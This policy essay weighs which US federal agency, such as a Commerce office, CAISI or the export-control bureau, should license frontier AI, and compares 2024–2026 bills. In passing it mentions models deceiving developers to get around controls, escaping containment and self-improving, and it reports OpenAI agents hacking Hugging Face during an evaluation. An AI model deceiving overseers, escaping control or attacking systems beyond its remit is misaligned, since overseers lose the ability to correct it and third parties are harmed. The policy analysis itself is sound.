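# Which US Federal Agency Should License Frontier AI?

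## What licensing would involve and what its home must provide

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies spend very large sums to train them. Under a licensing law, a developer would need the government's permission before training, using or releasing such a model, much as federal law already requires permission to run a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug. Members of Congress have discussed the idea since at least 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. Any such law must give licensing a home, meaning the agency or other body that grants, refuses and withdraws licences. Candidates include the Commerce Department, its export-control bureau, the Energy Department, Homeland Security, a group led from the White House,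 a new independent agency, and an industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought no federal agency was well suited to licensing frontier AI. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), he argued that a licensing regime's success would depend as much on its implementation as on its terms.

In early December 2026 no federal statute requires a licence for a frontier model. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in the autumn, says there is no legal authority to halt one either. That is true of laws written for AI, but not necessarily of older export statutes. State laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*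 (2026). The accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but only MONITOR is described as a full licensing regime. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will control it by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities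 are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and the Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The scope and timing of any law therefore seem uncertain, as the law firm Crowell & Moring also concludes in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### What counts as a licence

Press accounts tend to use "block" for several different powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the headline of a September report on a Senate draft, could describe either a licence or an emergency order. The two work very differently, and some lighter instruments are similar to both.

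The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 is a useful example because it contains four of these instruments but no licence for models.

The first is registration. The bill would create a public federal registry of the larger frontier developers and require them to disclose their ultimate owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Commerce would learn who is operating at the frontier without having to approve them.

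Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four triggers: someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or gains unauthorized access to them; a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm; the developer loses control of the model; or the model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

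Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to carry out the audits. The bill's licensing regime would therefore cover auditors rather than models. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026, as summarized in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for independent audits to verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model. If a failed audit bars release, the auditor is in effect licensing the model.

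Finally, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a developer's work, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The order could cover models that the developer uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary.

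Licensing keeps a model from being released until an official approves it, whereas that emergency power leaves a model in use until an official intervenes. This tends to change who bears the burden of proof. A licence applicant has to show that its model is safe enough, but a secretary who wants to stop a running model has to show that it is dangerous, and has to do so quickly, often with the developer's own data.

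Two other designs fall in between. One proposed framework would require every developer to submit a new model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could ship the model after a deadline even if testing was unfinished. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) observes that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to enforce it. If CAISI were short-staffed, models would be released when the deadline passed, whether or not testing was complete. Under a true licence with no deadline, the same shortage would hold up releases because developers could not ship without approval.

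Anthropic's own draft bill is further from licensing. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, Commerce would have to sue, and a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model.

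Something like a licence can also exist without a statute. In mid-2026 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only as a limited preview at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards this as government approval in practice. It can fairly be called de facto licensing, meaning a nominally voluntary review that a developer cannot safely skip because the government holds other powers over the company.

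### From application to appeal

The most useful public sketch of a real licence is barely two pages long. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King attached it to a letter of 16 April 2024 to the four colleagues then leading the Senate's work on AI. The text, published by the Office of Senator Reed (2024), covers only four "extreme risks": help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It leaves out bias, fraud, jobs and elections, which the senators thought other laws should address.

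**Coverage.** A licensing system first needs a rule for which models require a licence. The senators proposed covering models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train and were either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. They took the number from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and wanted it reviewed regularly. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 adds a financial test. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a company training very large models only if the company had annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Computing power is a convenient measure for a regulator because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Revenue and spending identify rich companies rather than dangerous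 models. Both kinds of threshold will become outdated, so the licensing agency needs authority to change them by rule without going back to Congress.

Smith set out three possibilities for when a developer would have to apply for a licence. It might need one licence before work begins and have to keep to its terms throughout. There might be separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. In his example, Microsoft would get a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply first to train a model there and then to deploy it. Or a developer might need a licence only to deploy, with the regulator looking back at how the training went. Smith warned against focusing only on deployment, because a rival state could steal a finished model from a badly secured cluster before anyone had applied to release it.

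The senators chose a middle course in which developers would notify the regulator before starting a training run and meet security standards during it, but would need a licence only before release. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers. That would also give the regulator a way to learn who is training what without depending wholly on developers coming forward.

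The applicant's own test results need checking, and the current proposals differ on who should do it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verification organizations, as Hashim and colleagues report. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluation was in its infancy and that developers kept discovering new capabilities after deployment. That worry still applies after nearly three years of practice. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, told reporters in December 2026 that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful.

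**Decision.** A test measures what a model can do, but the senators' licence would depend on whether the developer had built in sufficient safeguards against the four risks. A model could score alarmingly on a hacking test and still qualify if its developer could show that customers could not access that capability. The decision would therefore depend largely on what counts as "sufficient", which the framework leaves the licensing agency to define.

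The agency could approve a model with conditions. Under the senators' tiers, a low-risk model could be released as open source for anyone to download, while a riskier one could be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. Smith would also require security measures, including access controls, programmes against insider threats, and hardware-level protection for the model's weights.

**Monitoring and withdrawal.** Smith also wanted licences to require developers to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs and to report dangers that testing missed. If a serious danger emerges, the regulator can suspend the licence. Suspension has a real effect when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but very little when the model is open-source, because other people already have copies on their machines. The lowest tier of the senators' scheme therefore involves the one decision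 the regulator could never reverse, and it depends entirely on the regulator having judged the risk correctly beforehand.

**Penalties and appeal.** The 2024 framework provides neither, but later proposals include penalties. FRONTIER would allow civil or criminal penalties for a company that defies an emergency order. Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on superintelligence, companies could be broken up and executives sent to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

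Unless Congress wrote different rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would govern appeals, and a developer refused a licence could ask a federal court to set the refusal aside as arbitrary or capricious. Before withdrawing a licence, an agency must usually give written notice and a chance to comply, though it may move faster if the breach is wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so courts would have much of the final say over what a vague licensing law means.

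### Who could run it

Five kinds of federal arrangement could hold these powers, and they differ chiefly in who can overrule the licensing official.

An office inside a department is the quickest to design. It uses the department's lawyers, budget and buildings, and its head answers to a secretary who answers to the president. Small drafting choices still matter, such as who appoints the head. MeriTalk's *Senate bill seeks to create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* reports that the bill that grew out of the 2024 framework would have put its office under an under secretary nominated by the White House. In the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary appoints the equivalent officer.

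The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also answers to the Secretary of Commerce, but it has its own statute. It already licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology, and it has its own investigators and can impose penalties.

An interagency committee pools officials from several departments. The usual example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The Treasury chairs it. The committee can negotiate conditions with the parties, but only the president can prohibit a deal.

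An independent commission sits outside the departments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Such commissions have traditionally had removal protection, a legal limit on the president's power to dismiss their leaders. The advocacy group ControlAI wants to move the government's existing AI testing institute out of the Commerce Department and build an independent agency from it. A new agency need not be independent, though, since Sanders's bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the president can ordinarily dismiss the head of a department at will.

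The last kind is a private body, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization. Brokers fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them. The SEC approves those rules and can review FINRA's disciplinary decisions. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a private body would do the daily work under a public agency's supervision.

The four senators considered most of this ground in 2024. They offered four homes, with these reasons:

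- **An interagency coordinating body**, perhaps modelled on CFIUS, to draw on each agency's subject expertise while keeping the agencies in communication.
- **The Commerce Department**, which could use BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its standards and measurement agency.
- **The Energy Department**, for its expertise in high-performance computing, its oversight of the National Laboratories, and its deep experience with restricted data, classified information and national security.
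- **A new agency**, because frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

The senators' letter is a thin argument for one home over another. They did not rank the options or list any drawbacks. They made a real case for Energy in two sentences, but for Commerce they did little more than name two of its parts. They gave a reason for creating a new agency but none for making it independent, and the word "independent" does not appear in that option. They left out Homeland Security, although they relied on its threat assessments for evidence. They did call the letter an attempt to start a dialogue. Smith's list from three months earlier had Commerce, Energy, and a new agency or independent commission, so the options were fairly settled by the time the senators wrote.

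The senators were firmer about staff. Whichever body got the power, they wanted it to have experts in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, on loan from other agencies if necessary, as well as skilled AI scientists and engineers. They also wanted it to report to Congress on new risks.

On 19 December 2024 the four and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024) and chose the Department of Commerce. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes an AI Safety Review Office there that would work with industry to defend frontier models against misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended, but the three leading proposals of December 2026 all start from Commerce too.

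### Six tests

Each step of licensing requires specific capabilities from the agency that runs it. Smith asked for technical expertise, enough money and computing power to build and test enforcement tools, and above all speed. Together with the requirements of the other steps, these give six tests for a licensing agency.

| Test | What the home would need |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute that lets it refuse or withdraw permission, and that covers the stage in question: training, internal use or release |
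| Technical expertise | People and computing power to run evaluations, or at least to catch a bad one |
| Handling of secrets | Cleared staff and secure systems for model weights, attack methods and weapons data |
| Enforcement experience | Investigators, lawyers and a record of saying no to companies that fight back |
| Independence | Funding, appointments and removal rules that keep both the industry and the president from dictating a decision |
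| Time to start | A short interval between the law's passage and the first competent decision |

Congress can give an agency legal authority with a paragraph of statute, but it cannot create a staff of machine-learning engineers or a track record that way. An agency that does badly on the first test may therefore still be a good choice, while one that does badly on the second or fourth would need years of help.

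The independence row combines two tests, independence from the president and independence from the licensed companies. A commission that the president cannot dismiss may still listen mainly to the companies it licenses, and a department head who stands up to the companies may give in after one call from the White House.

Legislation usually gives too little weight to time. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act gave its new under secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules, and these statutory deadlines would start running before the office had hired many people.

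### A case to follow

Suppose a developer applies to release a new model and discloses in its application that, in its own tests, the model could break into well-defended computer networks. The developer already uses the model internally and wants to keep using it while the regulator reviews the application.

That last fact creates an immediate problem. Under the senators' framework the licence attaches to release, so internal use would continue while the application was pending, subject only to the security and safeguard duties that apply during development. MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, also requires approval before release. SAFE would have evaluators test a model before internal deployment as well as before release. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced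 model or deploys it internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Internal use has already proved dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that involved no customers.

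A detailed record of how the model got into a hardened network is useful evidence, but it is also close to a manual for repeating the attack, and it may describe flaws that nobody has yet repaired. The regulator has to store that record safely and find people who can read it. It also has to decide whether to accept the developer's account of its safeguards or test them by running its own attacks on the model, which would take realistic target networks and several skilled people for some weeks.

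The agency must then decide whether to license the model, and on what terms. The capability that helps an intruder break into a system also helps a defender find the vulnerability first, and the senators acknowledged in 2024 that powerful models could help with cyber defence. The agency could refuse. It could license the model for a short list of vetted customers, such as companies that maintain widely used software. Or it could allow a general release, on condition that the public version blocks requests for help with attacks and that the developer monitors for people who bypass this safeguard. The developer wants a general release and has a competitor a few months behind.

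## A new office in the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department is attractive as a home for licensing mainly because it already has people who test AI models. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, it had published tests of one model from each company, which it ran jointly with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the body CAISI in June 2025 and described it as the industry's main government contact for testing.

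A licensing office that grew out of CAISI would therefore start with some staff who have run evaluations and with companies that are used to sending it their models. It could also draw on NIST's long experience writing technical standards, which a licensing law needs so that "safe enough" means the same thing for every applicant. MeriTalk reports that under Senator Cantwell's framework, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, covering risks that include loss of human control and autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it again from January.

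Supporters of a statute think the weakness of CAISI's agreements with developers is that they are voluntary. Schiff argued in October that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to last, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that delays a model for more testing falls behind a rival that doesn't. A law requiring the same tests of every developer would remove that disadvantage.

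Some Republicans also want a role for Commerce. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas would have the department decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and would require their developers to report dangerous activity to it within seven days. For the most serious incidents, such as evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

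Competition over committee jurisdiction in Congress is probably a factor too. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. An office in an existing department leaves those jurisdictions largely unchanged.

The case for Commerce is much weaker on enforcement. NIST is not a regulator, and its standards are voluntary unless another body makes them binding. It has little experience penalizing companies or defending license denials in court. A Commerce licensing office would have to hire its own lawyers and investigators or borrow them from the department's export-control bureau.

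### Six designs for one department

Congress has seen at least six proposals for a Commerce regulator, and they differ widely in what the regulator could do. The earliest, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), came out of the four senators' licensing framework.

The next design dropped the licence for models. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026. It would have given CAISI a statutory basis and a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Every large frontier developer would have had to retain at least one verification organization licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Developers that broke the rules would have faced civil penalties and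 injunctions. But *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that a developer could still have released a model after a bad audit, though it would have had to disclose the result and perhaps pay a penalty. The commentary calls the draft a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill, and supports it as a visibility bill because the government currently sees so little.

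*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors broke it up because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The provisions on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This version does not mention CAISI. It gives most of CAISI's intended duties to a new under secretary and gives the commerce secretary the emergency power that the June draft lacked.

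Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, so far without Obernolte's support. The revision would override only weaker state laws, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. The revised bill's text was not yet available by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

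Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

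| Design | Who decides | Who appoints that person | Who tests | Does release need approval? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024), with the senators' framework behind it | Under secretary heading an AI Safety Review Office | President, with Senate confirmation | Developer shows that its safeguards suffice; the office judges them | Yes, under the framework | The office, by refusing a licence |
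| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | CAISI director | Commerce secretary | Private organizations licensed by CAISI | No | Nobody because of a bad audit; a court could issue an injunction for breaking the rules |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Under secretary for rules and auditors; secretary for emergency orders | Commerce secretary appoints the under secretary | Private organizations licensed by the under secretary | No | Commerce secretary, by temporary order |
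| FRONTIER Act (revised, November 2026) | New regulator in Commerce | Not reported | Private verification organizations | No | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Not reported for CAISI's head | Government evaluators inside the companies | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Not reported | Private verification organizations | Yes | The regulator, by withholding approval |

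The last three rows mostly follow Hashim and colleagues, who do not report how each office's head would get the job.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Under SAFE, developers would have to meet safety standards set by the government. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. CAISI, a standards body, would then be setting the pace of an industry, which is a bigger job than granting licences and unlike anything it has done so far.

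MONITOR requires a decision on every covered release, so a slow office would delay releases across the industry. SAFE needs fewer formal decisions but many more technical staff. If the government placed eight evaluators in each of five companies, for example, it would need forty people who could follow frontier research. Each of them could probably earn far more working for the company they were watching.

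### How the July FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order to stop a model after a preliminary determination that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too close. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

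These limits protect developers from a secretary who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. They also mean the government has to keep proving its case about a model that may not have changed.

The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Other agencies would need different grounds to act against the same model, so choosing Commerce under this bill would largely rule out the alternatives.

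The coverage rules have two gaps that an office in any department would inherit. First, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would not count as large, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit. Second, the under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds by rule but could not lower them. The bill directs the under secretary to take account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

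Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would have to retain a private organization for continuing assessment. The organization would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement is as much political as technical, because a model might speed up drug discovery and also make it slightly easier to start a pandemic, and no test can show how much added risk the faster discovery would justify. The bill would have the private organization make this judgement first, under rules and plans that the under secretary approves.

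### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

Both companies accept a federal role for Commerce. They have been more cautious about letting the department refuse a release.

The design described earlier, in which CAISI must test each new model but cannot block it, comes from OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint. Developers would get a predictable release date, and the government would learn what a model can do before the public has it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that published a marked-up copy of the blueprint, identified two choices that OpenAI had left open. The first is who does the testing. The blueprint assumes that a new industry of private assessors will emerge, but the institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. The second is what happens when a developer releases a model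 against the testers' advice. Under the blueprint, developers would be liable for severe harms, and taking part in testing would not give them blanket legal protection. The blueprint states this as a principle but does not specify how a court would apply it.

Liability gives a company good reason to act on a bad test result, since the result would be key evidence in any lawsuit. It works less well for the disasters that these bills are mainly about, because a large developer could pay for a billion dollars of damage but not for a pandemic. Past some level of harm, the threat of a lawsuit adds no further incentive.

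Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce could halt a model only by suing. The judge would have life tenure and would not answer to the president, which gives real protection against a commerce secretary who favours a company or holds a grudge against one. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within days and sometimes within hours, so the usual objection that courts are slow is less serious than the problem of evidence. The government would have to bring proof about a model that its developer understands far better, and the judge would have no technical staff to help weigh it. The court route therefore needs a well-staffed CAISI at least as much as a licence does.

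Anthropic seems to have changed its position since then. According to Common Dreams, the outline Amodei published on 30 November includes independent safety testing, with government authority to block models judged unsafe, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before developing its models further. It also calls for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. The outline is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's own draft, though Amodei still opposes a full pause.

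Other parts of the industry object even to the audits. NetChoice, a trade group, said the June draft's auditing and data-sharing rules could put companies' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is reasonable, because whoever audits a frontier model will see information that competitors and foreign governments would pay a lot for. But it applies to any regulator that examines the models closely.

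### Too small and too close to the secretary

The most obvious objection to building a licensing regime on CAISI is its small size. In the 2024 budget, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute. A developer that barely qualified for the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act would have spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, more than 300 times as much. A regulator can spend less than the companies because checking a test costs less than training a model, but it needs enough computing power and skilled people to notice when a company's own test was too easy.

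The body has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had left by late July 2026. Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had joined in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety. Each departure from such a small organization takes away much of its knowledge of the companies' models.

The secretary's control over CAISI may be a harder problem. Lutnick created CAISI in its present form, as the Washington Examiner notes, and no statute requires the department to keep it. When he renamed the institute, he also shifted its emphasis from AI safety in general towards national security and American competitiveness. Another secretary could change that emphasis again or reassign the institute's staff.

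Lutnick's record is now part of the argument. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Lau and colleagues, who cite the New York Times for this account, add that a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, though nobody has shown that they did. He is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. A frontier developer that was refused a licence would have at least as much reason as Nvidia to send its lawyers to the secretary, who would make the final decision under several of these designs.

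Supporters of a Commerce office can reply that Congress could fix both problems in the bill by requiring a Senate-confirmed head and authorizing adequate funds. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries with Senate confirmation, and S. 5616 would have followed that practice. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, ten times the 2024 figure.

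The July FRONTIER Act did neither of these things. It created the under secretary in a single line of its definitions, left the appointment to the secretary, and authorized no money. Because it also made no provision for CAISI, the new office would not automatically get CAISI's staff or its agreements with developers, which are the best reason for choosing Commerce. This is the easiest defect to repair, since one added sentence could transfer CAISI to the new office.

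Senate confirmation would help make the licensing official independent, partly for a constitutional reason. Congress may let a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, and in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Supreme Court held that such officers cannot make final decisions for the executive branch without review by a superior. If the secretary appoints the licensing official, the secretary must therefore be able to overrule that official. Congress could instead give a Senate-confirmed under secretary the final say within the department, and senators could use the confirmation hearing to extract promises about how he or she would use it. Confirmation would protect licensing decisions much less from the White House than from the secretary, because the president could still dismiss the under secretary the day after an unwelcome refusal.

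Authorized funds have a similar limit, because the money arrives only if Congress also appropriates it, usually year by year. The June draft's CAISI provisions would also have expired after three years, according to the Cato Institute. An expiry date suits licensing badly, because an engineer might not leave a well-paid job for an office with an end date, and a company that disliked its licence conditions might wait for the provisions to expire. A short term may suit an experiment in transparency, and it would give Congress a reason to look again at a fast-moving field.

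I think the reply succeeds on size, provided that the money is actually appropriated, and only partly succeeds on control.

 That leaves the question of whether CAISI's testers should take part in licensing at all.

### Should the testers also license?

Of the three current bills, only SAFE would have Commerce do both the testing and the blocking. One argument for separating the two jobs is that developers are more candid with an agency that cannot punish them, which is partly why they have shared models with CAISI. If the same staff could refuse a licence, a company's lawyers would want to review every message to them, and engineers would stop mentioning odd results that no rule required them to report. Requiring engineers by law to volunteer their concerns would be much harder than requiring access to a model. The United States applies the same reasoning to air safety. The National Transportation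 Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules and certifies aircraft. The board can criticize the FAA's decisions freely because it did not make them.

The same example suggests another reason to keep testing separate from licensing. An office that has licensed a model has some stake in the model being safe and may be slow to accept later evidence that it isn't, while separate testers would have no earlier approval to defend.

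The main argument for keeping testing and licensing together is that expertise is scarce. Few people can tell whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the skill or because the testers gave it poor tools. If those people all work for the testing body, the licensing official has to rely on a written summary, which may leave out details that determine whether safeguards are "sufficient" or "insufficient". Two offices would also need two sets of secure systems and a handover for every application.

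The Food and Drug Administration offers a compromise, because it reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve a drug but does not produce the evidence itself. Drug companies run the clinical trials, and the agency's scientists examine the data, sometimes redoing the analysis. A Commerce office could work similarly if CAISI kept its own testers, a separate group of officials made the licensing decisions, and the testers could publish a summary of their findings whatever the decision was. Publication matters most, because a secretary would find it harder to overrule a bad result quietly.

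Handing the tests to private organizations separates the two jobs more sharply but makes the testers depend on the companies they test. Under the July FRONTIER Act, each developer would hire its own assessor. With about five frontier companies in the market, an assessor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its possible business. To counter this, the bill would require applicants for an assessor's licence to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether assessors had remained independent. The under secretary would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

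That last rule gives assessors a strong reason to report problems, possibly too strong. An assessor can protect its licence by listing forty possible weaknesses in every report, but officials will then struggle to find the one that matters. The rule would work better if assessors also had to rank their warnings and say which ones should prevent release.

On balance, government testers look like the better choice while there are so few companies to test. Private organizations would make more sense if the number of covered developers grew, or if Congress refused to pay for enough public staff.

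### The network-breaking model under MONITOR

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer described earlier, whose model can break into well-defended networks, would need the Commerce regulator's approval before releasing it. A private verification organization would check the developer's claims.

The first practical problem is securing the record of the attacks. The verification organization needs the record to judge how dangerous the model is, so the organization's security has to be as good as the developer's. The regulator also needs at least part of the record, and a new office would have to borrow secure systems until it built its own.

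Suppose the organization confirms that the model can do what the developer reported. It also finds that the public version refuses most requests for help with attacks, but that a skilled user can get around the refusals in a few hours. The developer replies that it can detect such users and cut them off. That is good enough only if the developer can do so quickly, and the regulator can find out only by having someone attack the system while the developer tries to catch them. CAISI's experience would be most useful in this test, even though private organizations do the main testing.

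The most defensible decision would be to approve the model for a short list of customers who maintain widely used software, and to postpone general release until the developer passes that second test. Defenders would get some time to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. The developer would lose sales and would probably complain to the commerce secretary, arguing that a competitor a few months behind will soon apply with a similar model. If the law lets the secretary overrule the regulator, the secretary is most likely to do so at this point. If the regulator keeps to its decision, the developer can sue, but the model stays off the general market in the meantime.

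The developer's staff would keep using the model internally in the meantime. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer could release the model without approval, but an emergency order could stop internal use as well.

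## The export-control bureau and its existing licensing powers

The offices proposed in those Commerce bills have not been created. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, already has licensing officers, criminal investigators and statutory authority. In June 2026 Anthropic received one letter issued under the bureau's powers and switched off its two most capable models worldwide the same evening. No other federal body has come as close to refusing a licence for a frontier model.

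BIS does well on several tests that CAISI fails. Its agents can make arrests, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations. Its officers routinely read classified intelligence about foreign buyers. They also see applicants' trade secrets, which the Act generally forbids them to disclose. The bureau can give orders to a single company without writing a new rule, so it could act against a dangerous model this week. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls can keep AI companies in line, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

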